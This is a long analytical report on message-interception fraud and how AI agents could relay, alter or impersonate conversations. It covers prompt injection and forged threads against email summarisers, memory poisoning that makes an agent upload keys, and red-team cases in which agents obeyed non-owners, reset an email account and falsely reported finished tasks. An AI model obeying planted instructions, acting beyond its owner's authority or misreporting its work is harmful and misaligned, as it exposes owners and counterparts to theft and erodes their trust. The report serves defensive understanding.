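By March 2026, phishing by Russian intelligence services had given intruders access to thousands of messaging accounts, according to *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a warning from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The warning covers linked devices, where the victim and the intruder both have access, and full takeovers, where the victim gives away a PIN and a verification code and loses access. A full takeover is much easier to notice.

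By June, the same services were also asking victims for the recovery keys to their message backups, as the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) explains. Such a key exposes old messages and remains valid if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, so the intruder could take over that account too.

An intruder who links a device to someone's messaging account can read the owner's messages and send new ones as the owner. WhatsApp automatically sends recent history to a newly linked device, and Signal gives the user the option of transferring it, according to MITRE's *Linked Devices* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods. SecurityWeek reports that intruders who attacked German targets in 2026 could read past chats and follow current ones.

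But a linked device doesn't let an intruder reliably hide messages from the owner, whose phone still receives all of them. If an intruder used one to send the packaging customer new bank details, the supplier would normally see both the message and the customer's reply. The intruder could delete them quickly, but the supplier might see them first. A linked device alone is therefore not enough for a full relay. An agent could still use it to learn what two people talk about, how they write and when a payment is due, and then use lookalike accounts to get between them.

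The main trace is an unfamiliar entry in the app's list of linked devices. Gen says that many victims don't know a second device is there, and Black warns that a compromise can go unnoticed for long periods because nobody monitors new links centrally. After a full takeover, group chats may hold other clues. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia targets Signal and WhatsApp accounts in cyber campaign* (2026) advises Signal users to look for anyone who appears twice in a member list, since a victim who has lost an account may have rejoined with a new one. It also warns that intruders sometimes rename a hijacked account "Deleted account". Signal notifies the group when a member changes their display name but not when someone deletes their account, so a notification that a member is now called "Deleted account" is a warning sign.

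### The call or the network path

An intruder can try to control the connection to an account instead of compromising the account itself. Before a browser opens a website, it looks up the site's numerical address. According to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report*, a Russian group called Forest Blizzard supplied false answers to these lookups for selected sites, including Microsoft's webmail, so users who tried to open their webmail reached a server that the group controlled. The server had no valid certificate, the signed record that a browser uses to check that it has reached the right site, so the browser displayed a warning. The group could read a user's email only if the user clicked past the warning. DomainTools notes that companies' security monitoring of their own equipment often doesn't cover home and small-office routers.

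Encryption greatly limits what an intruder on the network can do. The intruder can usually see which services a user contacts, and can block the connection, but can't read or edit what passes over it unless the user makes a mistake. Ordinary email is more exposed because the encryption usually covers each leg of the journey separately, so someone who controls a mail server between two legs can change a message in transit.

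Criminals who take over a phone channel usually target the number. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades a mobile network to transfer a victim's service to the criminal's own phone. The criminal then receives the victim's calls and texts, including any login codes, so a call to a number already on file can reach the wrong person. The attack is hard to hide for long because the victim's phone loses service. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of about $17.4 million. A stolen number lets a criminal answer in the victim's place, but altering what two people say to each other in a live call is a separate, harder task.

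### What the fraud figures leave out

These cases show that interception works, but not how common it is. Some evidence suggests that similar frauds were growing before criminals had capable language models. Between 2018 and 2019, Norfund's bank, DNB, recorded a 32% rise in cases like Norfund's and a 65% rise in the amount fraudsters tried to steal.

The FBI's $3.05 billion total for business email compromise in 2025 averages about $123,000 per complaint, well above the $40,000 invoice in the packaging case. But the total is not limited to hijacked relationships, and it isn't broken down by the position the intruders used. The FBI's definition covers scams that use compromised email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meeting apps, whether the criminal gets in by persuasion or by breaking into a computer.

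Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for about $30.3 million, or 1% of the losses. This is probably an undercount, because a victim usually can't tell whether software wrote an email. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams likewise don't realise how much the criminals relied on AI. A complete count would also include AI-written messages from strangers, so it would not measure Infinite Impostors.

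### Comparing the four positions

To run a full relay, an intruder must be able to hold back messages in both directions. Lookalike addresses make this easy once both sides are replying to them, but the intruder first has to learn that the relationship exists and persuade both sides to switch. The intruder can learn of the relationship through a hijacked account or a linked device. Intruders are therefore more likely to combine positions than to rely on a single one, and the Norfund fraud seems to have involved such a combination.

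| Position | What the intruder can read | What the intruder can change | What the intruder can suppress | Main traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike addresses facing both sides | Everything sent to the false addresses, and nothing else | Any message sent to them | Any message sent to them | False addresses in both mailboxes; newly registered domains |
| Takeover of one real account | The whole mailbox, including old messages | Can write as the owner, or divert a message and send on an altered copy | Replies and security alerts, by means of mailbox rules | Unusual logins; unfamiliar rules; copies that the other side keeps |
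| Hidden device linked to a messaging account | New messages and often some history | Can write as the owner, but can't alter what others send | Very little, because the owner's phone still receives everything | An unfamiliar entry in the list of linked devices; messages the owner did not write |
| Control of the call or network path | Calls and texts to a stolen number; email on a compromised server; encrypted web traffic only if the user ignores a warning | Whatever the intruder can read on the path; a stolen number also allows calls and texts in the owner's name | Can block connections, or receive calls and texts in the owner's place | Certificate warnings; a phone that loses service; sent and received copies that differ |

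## What an AI agent can do inside the conversation

An agent that controls the path between two people can relay their messages unchanged, alter a detail in one of them, or send a new message while posing as one of the two people. Each action carries a different risk of discovery. The thief who stole the Israeli start-up's $1 million did all three by hand.

### Relaying, altering and imitating

Relaying is the easiest to keep up because the two people supply the content. An agent between the packaging supplier and its customer can pass on a joke about the damp pallets without understanding it. Even if the two spoke by phone, they would find no contradiction, since both remember the same messages. The agent's main risk is that somebody notices signs of the interception, such as a slightly wrong address or an odd delay. A pure relay yields only what the two people choose to write, which may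 be enough for a spy but doesn't divert any money to a thief.

An agent can divert money by altering a detail, such as the account number on an invoice, but it must then hide the discrepancy from both people. If the bookkeeper replies that she has paid into the account ending 4417, the agent must change that number too before the supplier reads it. When the money fails to arrive, the supplier will ask about it, and forwarding that question would expose the fraud. The agent then has to suppress the question or answer it in the bookkeeper's name, so altering messages tends to lead to imitating the people who send them.

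An agent that imitates someone outright has to supply the content itself, using only what it has read. The supplier's mailbox may contain the argument about the pallets, but not what the two people said over lunch. Private jokes are harder still, because the agent has to recognise an odd remark as a joke before it can joke back. The real person can also contradict the imitation at any time.

An agent in the middle can avoid some of these problems by forwarding any question that only the supplier can answer. Shared memories are therefore weak protection against an agent that relays almost everything. But the agent can't safely forward questions about the details it changed. If the bookkeeper asks why the supplier has moved to a new bank, the real supplier will say that it hasn't. The agent has to answer that question itself, so the quality of its imitation matters most in the few messages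 closest to the theft.

### Honeybot

Programs that get their victims to supply the conversation are older than modern language models. In *Honeybot, Your Man in the Middle for Automated Social Engineering* (2010), Lauinger, Pankakoski and colleagues reported testing one on public chat channels. They wanted to avoid the weakness of the chatbots of the time, which people quickly recognised. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people who had exchanged three messages with a chatbot rated it 80% likely to be a bot, compared with 4% for a human partner.

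Honeybot greeted a user who had just joined a channel. When that user replied, it sent the reply to a second user chosen at random, then forwarded each person's messages to the other, swapping the nicknames. Both people thought they were talking to the owner of the bot's nickname. The program also blocked email addresses and other contact details, which the researchers did partly to protect people's privacy. A real attacker, like anyone running a relay, would have reason to block them to stop the two people from finding another way to talk.

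The program ran for 74 days on one dating channel and started 2,574 conversations there. It could insert its own link into a conversation or replace a link that one person had sent to the other. For comparison, the researchers ran simpler bots that sent links without relaying anything.

| How the link arrived on the dating channel | Users who clicked |
|---|---|
| Posted publicly to everyone | 1.7% |
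| Sent in an unsolicited private message | 18.7% |
| Sent by a bot that said hello and answered a stock question, with no second person | 37.0% |
| Inserted into a relayed conversation at a random point | 64.8% (377 of 582) |
| Substituted for a link the other person had sent | 76.1% (35 of 46) |

The highest figure is the least certain because it is based on only 46 links. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 86%, so the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. On the other two channels in the study, users clicked only three of nine replaced links. The result for inserted links is more certain and in some ways more surprising, because Honeybot used generic text that took no account of what the two people were discussing. A language model could write text that fitted the topic, although the generic text already worked on most people.

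The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the 18.7% includes people who would never answer a stranger, while everybody in the relayed conversations had already answered one. This probably explains some of the difference.

Honeybot could also change a speaker's apparent sex, because men and women were unevenly represented on some channels. It did this with a dictionary of 60 words, making substitutions such as "lady" for "gentleman". The median conversation lasted 317 seconds with this feature and 112 seconds without it. These crude substitutions apparently kept strangers talking for longer, but the conversations were still very short compared with a business relationship that includes six years of invoices.

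Honeybot's larger limit is that it intercepted no existing relationship. It paired strangers who were passing the time, and Lauinger and colleagues wrote that they could not intrude on conversations already under way. They proposed a way to target two particular people but never tried it. The bot would copy both victims' profiles on a social network, send each of them a friend request from the other's copy, and forward messages between the copies and the real accounts. This is close to the rental fraud that Zafar and colleagues imagined 16 years later. Honeybot's only test on Facebook used two invented profiles and produced five conversations, in which four of the ten people clicked.

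### Changing one detail in a phone call

Lee's *Audio-jacking* describes a demonstration that IBM published in early 2024, in which a program relayed a live call between two people discussing a payment and changed only the sentences that gave out a bank account number. The program converted each sentence into text, and a language model checked whether the speaker was giving out an account number. If not, the program played the original sound to the listener. If so, the model rewrote the sentence with a false number, and the program read it aloud in a copy of the speaker's voice that the team had prepared beforehand.

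Almost everything each person heard was therefore what the other had really said, in their real voice. Lee considers a fake voice relatively easy to detect if it is used for a whole conversation, and says that copying a voice takes three seconds of recorded speech. Before language models, the hard part would have been following the meaning. The model could recognise that "it" in "Could you repeat it?" referred to the account number, which a search for fixed phrases would have missed.

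The demonstration had several weaknesses. The program had to contact a language model and a voice service over the internet, which caused a lag, so the team had it say it needed a second to look up the number. The copied voice also had to match the speaker's tone and speed. Lee reports no trials with people who were unaware of the test, and the false account did not exist. The team spent most of its time getting sound from a microphone into the program. A criminal would have the harder job of getting into the call. According to Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls*, that would mean infecting a victim's phone or compromising a calling service.

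IBM's program also shows how one alteration can make others necessary. The team instructed the model to change an account number only when a speaker gave out their own. If the listener had read the false number back to check it, the program would apparently have played it unchanged, and the speaker would have heard the mistake. Better instructions could cover that case, but only if the attacker anticipated it.

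### What faster voice systems have changed

Fake voices have become much faster to produce since then, but mostly in a way that helps human impostors. Voice conversion makes one person sound like another as they talk. According to *Expose Your Disguise* (2026), a paper on tracing the person behind a converted voice, these systems now have a delay of less than a tenth of a second. They also keep the original speaker's rhythm and emphasis, which a text-to-speech system has to generate.

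Lasa, Alobera and López (2025), in *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime*, describe how their security company, NCC Group, used real-time voice cloning. The company needed as little as five minutes of recorded speech and could train a voice model in a few hours. Its staff made calls in the copied voice from a faked phone number. TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning* reports that, in security tests on real organisations, they obtained confidential information and persuaded people in key operational roles to act on their behalf.

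Voice conversion can make an attacker sound like the chief executive, but it saves no labour because a person still has to do the talking. An agent without a human speaker must work out what was said, decide on a reply and turn it into speech. A program like IBM's must also process the relevant part of a sentence before it can determine whether to change it. Faster computers can shorten that wait but can't remove it.

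Fully automated calls nevertheless seem to have become practical. *SENTRY* (2026), a paper on detecting fake voices during calls, cites a large study in which AI-generated voices got more than 36% of people to comply in emotionally charged scenarios. According to that study, several commercial voice systems are already cheap enough to make automated phone fraud profitable. These findings concern voices that call someone and make a request, so they give little indication of how well an agent could insert a false sentence into a call between two people who know each other.

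### Writing like a particular person

An agent that writes has time to get the words right, because nobody expects an email within a second. Several research groups have tested how well language models can imitate a specific person, with either the person's friends or software judging the imitations.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, recruited 114 judges to chat for three minutes at a time with somebody they knew or with a model posing as that person. The models imitated 12 people, who had supplied their own message histories. The best imitation passed as human in 44% of its conversations. The judges also doubted some of the real people, who passed in only 71% of theirs.

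The best imitator was a small model fine-tuned (trained further) on the person's own messages and connected to a searchable memory built from them. The fine-tuning cost less than $5 in computing. The best of the larger models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model. It had the memory and a sample of the person's chat but no extra training, and it passed 25% of the time.

The judges who identified the models most reliably asked about the present, such as where the person was or what had happened in a recent football broadcast. An agent with web access could now look up the broadcast, but it still couldn't say where the supplier was without access to their calendar or phone location.

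Knowing a person makes it much easier to tell their messages from an AI's imitations. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built several imitations of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. Judges saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed with the imitations' answers and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written each. Seven acquaintances put the real answer first more often than any imitation, while five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the imitations to the real answers. Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, and searching old messages helped most with opinions. An intruder in a mailbox has the messages needed for both methods, but would be writing to people who, like the acquaintances, know the mailbox's owner.

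*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task. A judge chatted with two participants at once and had to say which was a particular friend. The friend was Wellyanto, the lead author, and the software imitating him drew on 434,085 messages from conversations going back to 2013. In ten rounds, Wellyanto was absent, and the software and another friend both posed as him. The judges picked the software seven times. In 20 further rounds, the software competed with Wellyanto himself, and the judges picked him 13 times. With so few rounds, neither result is reliably different from chance. In a separate study with only human players, the judges identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is also not reliably different from chance.

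The game doesn't show that people can't recognise their friends in writing, because it gave them little chance to use what they knew. The players had to discuss set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The researchers chose this format to prevent questions like what one friend had given another for a birthday, which would have ended the game at once. Shared memory came up at least once, when the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the judge had been on a bachelor trip. The software received the same exchange and didn't respond to it. Its memory may have been weaker because the researchers had removed other people's names from the archive to protect their privacy, which a thief would have no reason to do.

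The software's style was recognisable but exaggerated. Judges complained that it used too many emojis and, in one format, the same greeting three times. One judge called the participants incompetent and grew suspicious when the software didn't object, because the real author would have.

### Is business email an easier case?

Much of what a supplier writes is formal and repetitive, which should make it easier to copy than chat between friends. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) seem to confirm this. They gave six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of what to write, then used software to judge whether the result matched a real text by that person. The software accepted about 96% of imitated emails but about 19% of imitated blog posts.

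Shared content probably explains much of the figure for emails, because the software compared each imitation with the very email that the summary described. Even when the models had only the summary and no samples of the person's writing, the software accepted about 85% of the emails. In a stricter test, it had to pick the writer of each email from 150 people. Its first five guesses included the right person for 80% of genuine emails, about 60% of imitations written with samples and 28% of those written without.

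Zeng and Nini (2026) reached the opposite overall conclusion in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*. Like Wang and colleagues, they tested GPT-4o on emails by employees of the energy company Enron. But they had the model rewrite a different person's text in the target's style, so shared content could not help the imitations pass. The imitations failed to get past six verification methods designed for forensic work, as did imitations of text messages and tweets. Some methods rejected the imitations more accurately than they rejected texts by other real people, partly because the model used a more varied vocabulary than people do.

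Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models that were current in January 2026 to write product reviews in the style of 100 real reviewers (*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*). Gemini 3 Pro passed a software check 32.5% of the time, and the others between 0% and 2.5%, but Gemini passed largely by copying. In each of two sets of reviews, it reproduced about 700 sentences exactly from the samples, while a comparison of the reviewers' own texts found 58 such matches. Gupta and Ishihara reasonably treat this as reuse rather than imitation, but it could help an intruder. An agent in the supplier's account can reuse the sentences the supplier always writes around an invoice and add one new line with the bank details.

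Zeng and Nini recount a criminal case that suggests these software checks are also far stricter than an ordinary reader. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a trip around the world, then impersonated her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and did the same. Forensic linguists later saw that he used them in different grammatical positions, but his emails had fooled at least some of the recipients for a time. He had advantages that an agent usually lacks, since he knew his wife intimately and she could not contradict him. But her correspondents had no reason to examine her punctuation, and a customer who expects an invoice is probably no more alert.

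### Crimes, demonstrations and autonomous attacks

The best evidence for interception comes from crimes committed by people, and most evidence about automation comes from experiments. The table covers the main cases described so far.

| Case | Who or what ran the conversation | Did messages pass between two real people? | Did the two already have a relationship? | Was it a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
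| Fraud on the Israeli start-up, 2019 | A person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud on Norfund, 2020 | People | Yes, at least in part | Yes | Yes |
| Starbuck's emails as his wife | A person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybot, 2010 | A simple program | Yes | No | No, a study of unwitting users |
| IBM's altered call, 2024 | A program with a language model | Yes | Staged | No |
| Week of WhatsApp chats by Gressel and colleagues | An AI agent | No | No | No, a study of volunteers |
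| Barracuda's staged attack, 2026 | People using an AI assistant | No | Staged | No |

The table includes no crime in which an autonomous agent ran the conversation or relayed messages between two people who already trusted each other. Zafar and colleagues illustrate the Infinite Impostor with a hypothetical fraud. Criminals do use the individual tools. BACS, Switzerland's federal cyber security office, describes scammers who look for recordings of a company's boss online, copy the voice and phone an employee to ask for an urgent payment. *Expose Your Disguise* mentions a video call in which scammers used live voice conversion and the victim made 15 transfers. In both examples, people direct the fraud and do not relay messages from a second honest party.

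The lack of a recorded case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because investigators would probably have to recover the intruder's software or records to tell an agent from a person.

There is also an economic reason to expect few cases so far. BACS argues that scammers adopt a new technology only once they can use it profitably in a scam. A large fraud like the start-up case already took little labour, and an agent would have added a risk of odd mistakes. Relays for small sums will be profitable only if getting into the conversations becomes cheap.

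## When the intruder works through a trusted AI assistant

To start a relay, an intruder usually has to break into an account or trick both sides into writing to false addresses. An assistant that reads its owner's mail may make this unnecessary, because anyone who can email the owner can send it text to read. If that text changes what the assistant tells its owner or writes to other people, the sender has influenced the conversation without controlling either account. The owner gave the assistant access, so neither side sees a new participant.

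### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy: a program with real authority that someone without that authority tricks into misusing it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote it. Nothing in the system stopped the compiler from using its own permission to carry out the user's request.

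An email assistant is easier to mislead than Hardy's compiler because a language model reads both instructions and emails as text, while the compiler received the file name in a separate field.

Suppose the bookkeeper in the packaging case has her assistant summarise the overnight mail and draft replies. One email, from an outsider, contains text about the supplier's bank account. The assistant reads it along with the real invoice, and its summary lists $40,000 due on Friday, payable to a new account. She uses these summaries every day and doesn't open the originals. The assistant also drafts a reply thanking the supplier for the new details, with the outsider copied in. If she sends it without reading it closely, the supplier receives a message from her real account and has good reason to answer it, and the outsider receives part of the correspondence.

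This counts as interception under the consent test set out earlier, because the assistant is changing and passing on messages in ways its owner never agreed to. Altering the summary is like changing a message in transit, except that it happens between the inbox and the reader. Opening the original invoice would therefore reveal the change, but comparing the supplier's sent folder with the customer's inbox would not. The outsider is also in a weaker position than someone running a relay. Unless the assistant keeps copying messages out, the outsider can't see how the bookkeeper responds, and can't suppress the supplier's question when the money doesn't arrive.

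### Altered summaries

A team led by Ben Gibney, a senior researcher at the security company Forcepoint, tested the first step of such an exchange in September 2026 (Ahmed, 2026, *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*). The genuine part of the test email mentioned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. The team added a forged second message to the body of the same email, with sender, recipient, date and subject lines, so that it looked like part of a longer thread. The forged message gave the date as 3 September and the amount as €46,200.

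The team made six versions. The forged message was in plain view, below 30 blank lines, or hidden, each with or without an explicit instruction to the AI. The summariser processed each version ten times. According to a Japanese account of the test, 三村's *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (2026), all 60 summaries contained the false amount and date. In the versions with an instruction, the summaries also left out all four true facts that the researchers had chosen in advance to check for.

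The result of sixty out of sixty is better read as six emails out of six. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word every time, so ten runs on one email are close to a single run repeated. The test also used only one email program and a summariser without safeguards, and 三村 warns against treating the result as a vulnerability in Claude or Outlook.

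The version that used visible text and no instruction is still hard to defend against. Although Ahmed describes the attack as indirect prompt injection, this version was a forged document, and the summariser reported what appeared to be the latest figure in it. A human assistant skimming the thread might have done the same, but would have been more likely to notice that the "second email" had never arrived separately.

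Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a related test that Forcepoint had run in August, using instructions hidden in the code that sets an email's layout. According to ReversingLabs, Gibney warned that the altered summaries looked legitimate even though they left out facts and included invented data.

Commercial assistants seem to resist better, though not consistently. The security company Permiso placed instructions in emails and asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise them. Copilot flagged the most obvious attempt, and in Outlook it ignored or refused the instructions in most cases. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in Teams, the chat program, Copilot was more likely to produce a normal-looking summary with the attacker's additions, which could take the form of a security alert.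 Permiso points out that users think of Copilot as one assistant and will use whichever version gives them an answer. Briefly's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* quotes the view that people who have learned to distrust suspicious emails don't extend that distrust to AI summaries. That is plausible, but confirming it would require studying users as well as testing software.

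Criminals are now trying the method. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the email security company Sublime Security observed a campaign of false invoices for about $88,000 on 22 October 2026. The emails, typically sent to financial controllers, included invented reply chains to persuade a human reader that a conversation was already under way, and instructions for AI agents in characters that a human reader couldn't see. The fraudsters could therefore send the same email whether a person or an agent was going to read it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda has also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both. These sightings don't show that any agent has obeyed the instructions.

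### Changing whom an agent trusts

A false entry in an agent's permanent notes can affect many more decisions than a false summary, which affects only one. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, runs on its owner's computer and can use the owner's email, files and payment accounts. It keeps notes about its owner, its own rules and past events, which it reads at the start of every session and can rewrite. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker adds content to those notes.

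The researchers connected one OpenClaw agent to Gmail, the computer's files and a test version of the payment service Stripe, and ran it with four language models in turn. In the first session, a message led the agent to record something false. In a later session, they made an ordinary-looking request and checked whether the agent did something harmful, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger, refunding customers or ending a contract in the owner's name. They tested 12 such acts and repeated every test five times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

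The researchers changed whom the agent trusted by editing its rules or its profile of the owner. In one case, they had it record an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location. When later asked to copy the owner's access keys to the backup location, the agent uploaded them to the attacker. It still classed the keys as sensitive, but the profile listed the destination as the owner's own.

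With no false entries, the agent carried out the harmful act in 10.0% to 36.7% of runs, depending on the model. With altered rules or profiles, the rate rose to 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 63.1% for GPT-5.4, 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. False memories had a higher average success rate than altered rules or profiles, at 74.4% compared with 64.3%. One false memory described a habit of issuing refunds, which made a batch of refunds look routine.

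Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's design and not in any particular model. The design matters, since every model did much worse once the notes were false. But the gap between 33% and 85% suggests the model matters a good deal too. Newer models have since replaced all four. The study also covers only what happens once an attacker can send the agent messages that it acts on. The researchers sent theirs through Telegram, a chat app of the kind OpenClaw owners use to give orders. An outsider who could only send email would probably succeed less often.

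In the packaging case, the attacker would want to plant a new phone number for the supplier. A careful bookkeeper confirming a change of bank might then ask her assistant for the number on file and call the fraudster. Wang, Tu and colleagues say false entries about trust are hard to detect because they are matters of preference, which no outside log can contradict. That is true of a backup location, but the bookkeeper could check the supplier's number against six years of invoices.

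### Taking orders from the wrong person

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave outsiders much freer access. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts, shared chat channels and wide control over the machines they ran on. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners and disclosed sensitive information. Agents were also vulnerable to identity spoofing, in which one person poses as another.

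In the first case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent owned by Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, Natalie pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, and eventually offered to reset the whole email account. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash carried out the reset and lost access to its mail. It had asked for confirmation before a drastic step, as a cautious agent should, but it asked Natalie, who wanted the step taken, instead of its owner, Chris.

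In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when they had not. An owner who suspects something is wrong therefore can't find out for certain by asking the agent.

The researchers aimed to show that such failures exist and did not estimate how common they are. They also ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should not be able to message an agent directly. That advice would be hard to follow in the packaging case, since a company's mailbox exists to receive messages from outsiders.

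### An assistant that leads its user to a false login

Attackers can also aim the planted text at the assistant's own user. ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI released in July 2025, operates a browser on remote servers and hands control to the user when a website asks for a password. Walston's *Double agents* describes how the security company Red Canary used this handover against a user. Walston wrote a prompt for an attacker to share with employees as their company's new assistant. When a user ran it, the agent opened a fake login page, described it as the company's official IT portal and asked the user to log in.

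Walston calls this an "AI-in-the-middle" attack. It abuses the relationship between the user and the assistant, and a stolen password would give the attacker access to the user's mailbox and, through it, the user's existing relationships. Because the browser runs on remote servers, the company's web filters and the security software on the user's laptop would probably miss the visit. In the demonstration, however, the user could see both the shared prompt and the false web address. Walston treats the scenario as hypothetical and expects some later tools to show users less.

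Walston's main advice is to protect the login, for example by accepting logins only from verified devices, which would stop a thief who has the password but no such device. The rule would presumably also block the agent's own remote browser, so a company that wanted staff to use agent mode would have to make an exception for it.

### The Drift and Binance thefts

In two real thefts, the attackers seem to have used an assistant's access without needing to fool it. The first involved Drift, a chatbot for company websites sold by the software firm Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Each connection relied on an access token, a secret that lets one program use an account at another service without a password. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those accounts, and Google's threat intelligence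 team said that more than 700 organisations might be affected. To Salesforce, the requests appeared to come from Drift, which had permission to make them.

The thieves abused the link between Drift and each company's Salesforce account. They did not need to talk to the chatbot, and the same theft would have worked against any connected program with equally broad access, whether or not it used AI. As with a stolen session, multi-factor authentication did not stop them. The theft exposed private exchanges between companies and their customers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said the thieves had copied the text of its customer support cases, in which it found 104 of its own access tokens. The thieves could read those exchanges, but they did not relay or change them.

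In the much larger Binance theft, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange on 29 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports Binance's explanation that the attackers used a fake job interview and a tampered program to reach engineers' computers. The breach began in June, grew through September and October, and exposed the systems of the developers who worked on Binance's wallets, which hold the keys to its cryptocurrency. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the wallet systems.

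The thieves abused a link inside the company, between the AI tool and the systems that accepted its requests. The fake interview exploited a new contact, and the thieves did not pose as one customer to another. Since they were already on engineers' computers, the case looks more like Barracuda's use of Copilot in a hijacked mailbox than like a planted email. The tool was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense if it could reach systems that the engineers could not; otherwise, it only saved the thieves some work.

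The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports a cyber expert's view that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack. The AI belonged to the victim, whereas in the Infinite Impostor the attacker brings the agent. A company's own tool already has permissions and connections that an outside agent would have to acquire one by one.

### Separating instructions from data

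Developers can try to make an assistant take orders only from its owner and treat everything else as information. They can train the model to do this, or filter incoming text for phrases that look like commands. A stricter design divides the work between two models. The first plans the steps using only the owner's request, and the second reads the outside text but can't use any tools. A planted instruction to forward the thread then has no effect, because forwarding isn't in the plan. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025.

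The division protects much less against false information. If the bookkeeper asks what she owes, the plan is to read the latest invoice and report the amount, so a forged €46,200 passes through as ordinary data. 三村 reports Forcepoint's warning that looking for hidden text or command-like wording will not catch every case. The forged thread would be easier to expose by checking its source. The mail server records each email it receives, so a summariser that took senders and dates from those records would have found one message instead of two. But if the false figure came from the supplier's hijacked account, the records would show a genuine email.

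### Narrow permissions

An assistant that can't send email can't forward the bookkeeper's correspondence, whatever instructions it reads. Shapira and colleagues note that running an agent on a separate machine lets the owner grant access service by service, for example by letting the agent read a calendar but not change it. Drift's stolen tokens would have been less useful to the attackers if each had given access only to the few records a chatbot needs.

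Limiting an assistant's permissions doesn't help when it misleads a person into doing the damage. Forcepoint's summariser needed only permission to read, since the loss would occur only when somebody paid the false figure it gave. Narrow permissions also conflict with an assistant's purpose. An assistant that handles a supplier's invoices has to read messages from outsiders and write to outsiders, and an intruder needs little more access than that.

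### Confirmation before acting

Wang, Tu and colleagues tested several defences on the agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable of their four models. The table gives the share of runs in which the harmful act still went ahead.

| Defence added to the agent | No false entry | Altered rules or profile | False memory | Malicious add-on program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
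| Facts about risk, such as that refunds are irreversible | 8.3% | 36.2% | 35.8% | 76.9% |
| Rules such as confirming before acting on outside systems | 13.3% | 49.2% | 55.0% | 75.4% |
| A checklist to complete before each action | 1.7% | 9.2% | 17.5% | 63.8% |

The rule about confirmation did worse than one might expect, probably because it was only more text for the model to weigh. The researchers wrote it into one of the files their own attacks could alter. The checklist worked far better, but only when the agent loaded it at the start of each session. The checklist largely failed against malicious add-on programs because some of them ran directly on the computer without the model examining their code.

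In a separate test on all four models, the researchers told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its notes. The share of false entries that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but the share of legitimate updates that got through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%. The researchers see this as a conflict between safety and the agent's ability to learn. The conflict may be milder in practice, since an owner could presumably approve the legitimate updates afterwards. But that would take time, and a request to save a supplier's new phone number looks the same whether the number is real or false.

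A stronger kind of confirmation is a control outside the model that holds every outgoing message or payment until a person releases it. Planted text can't override this control, but it can still mislead the person: a bookkeeper who has read a false summary will approve the false payment. The approval screen would have to show her the full address and account number, taken from the payment itself, next to the ones she used last time. Even then, a mismatch wouldn't prove fraud, because the supplier might really have changed banks.

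## Interception between AI agents

Suppose the packaging supplier also hands its invoicing to an agent. The bookkeeper's assistant can then ask the supplier's agent for the latest invoice, compare it with the order and prepare the payment without anyone reading the exchange. An intruder between the two agents only has to send a false message that the receiving model will act on, and doesn't need to copy the supplier's style or know about the damp pallets.

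### How agents pass on work

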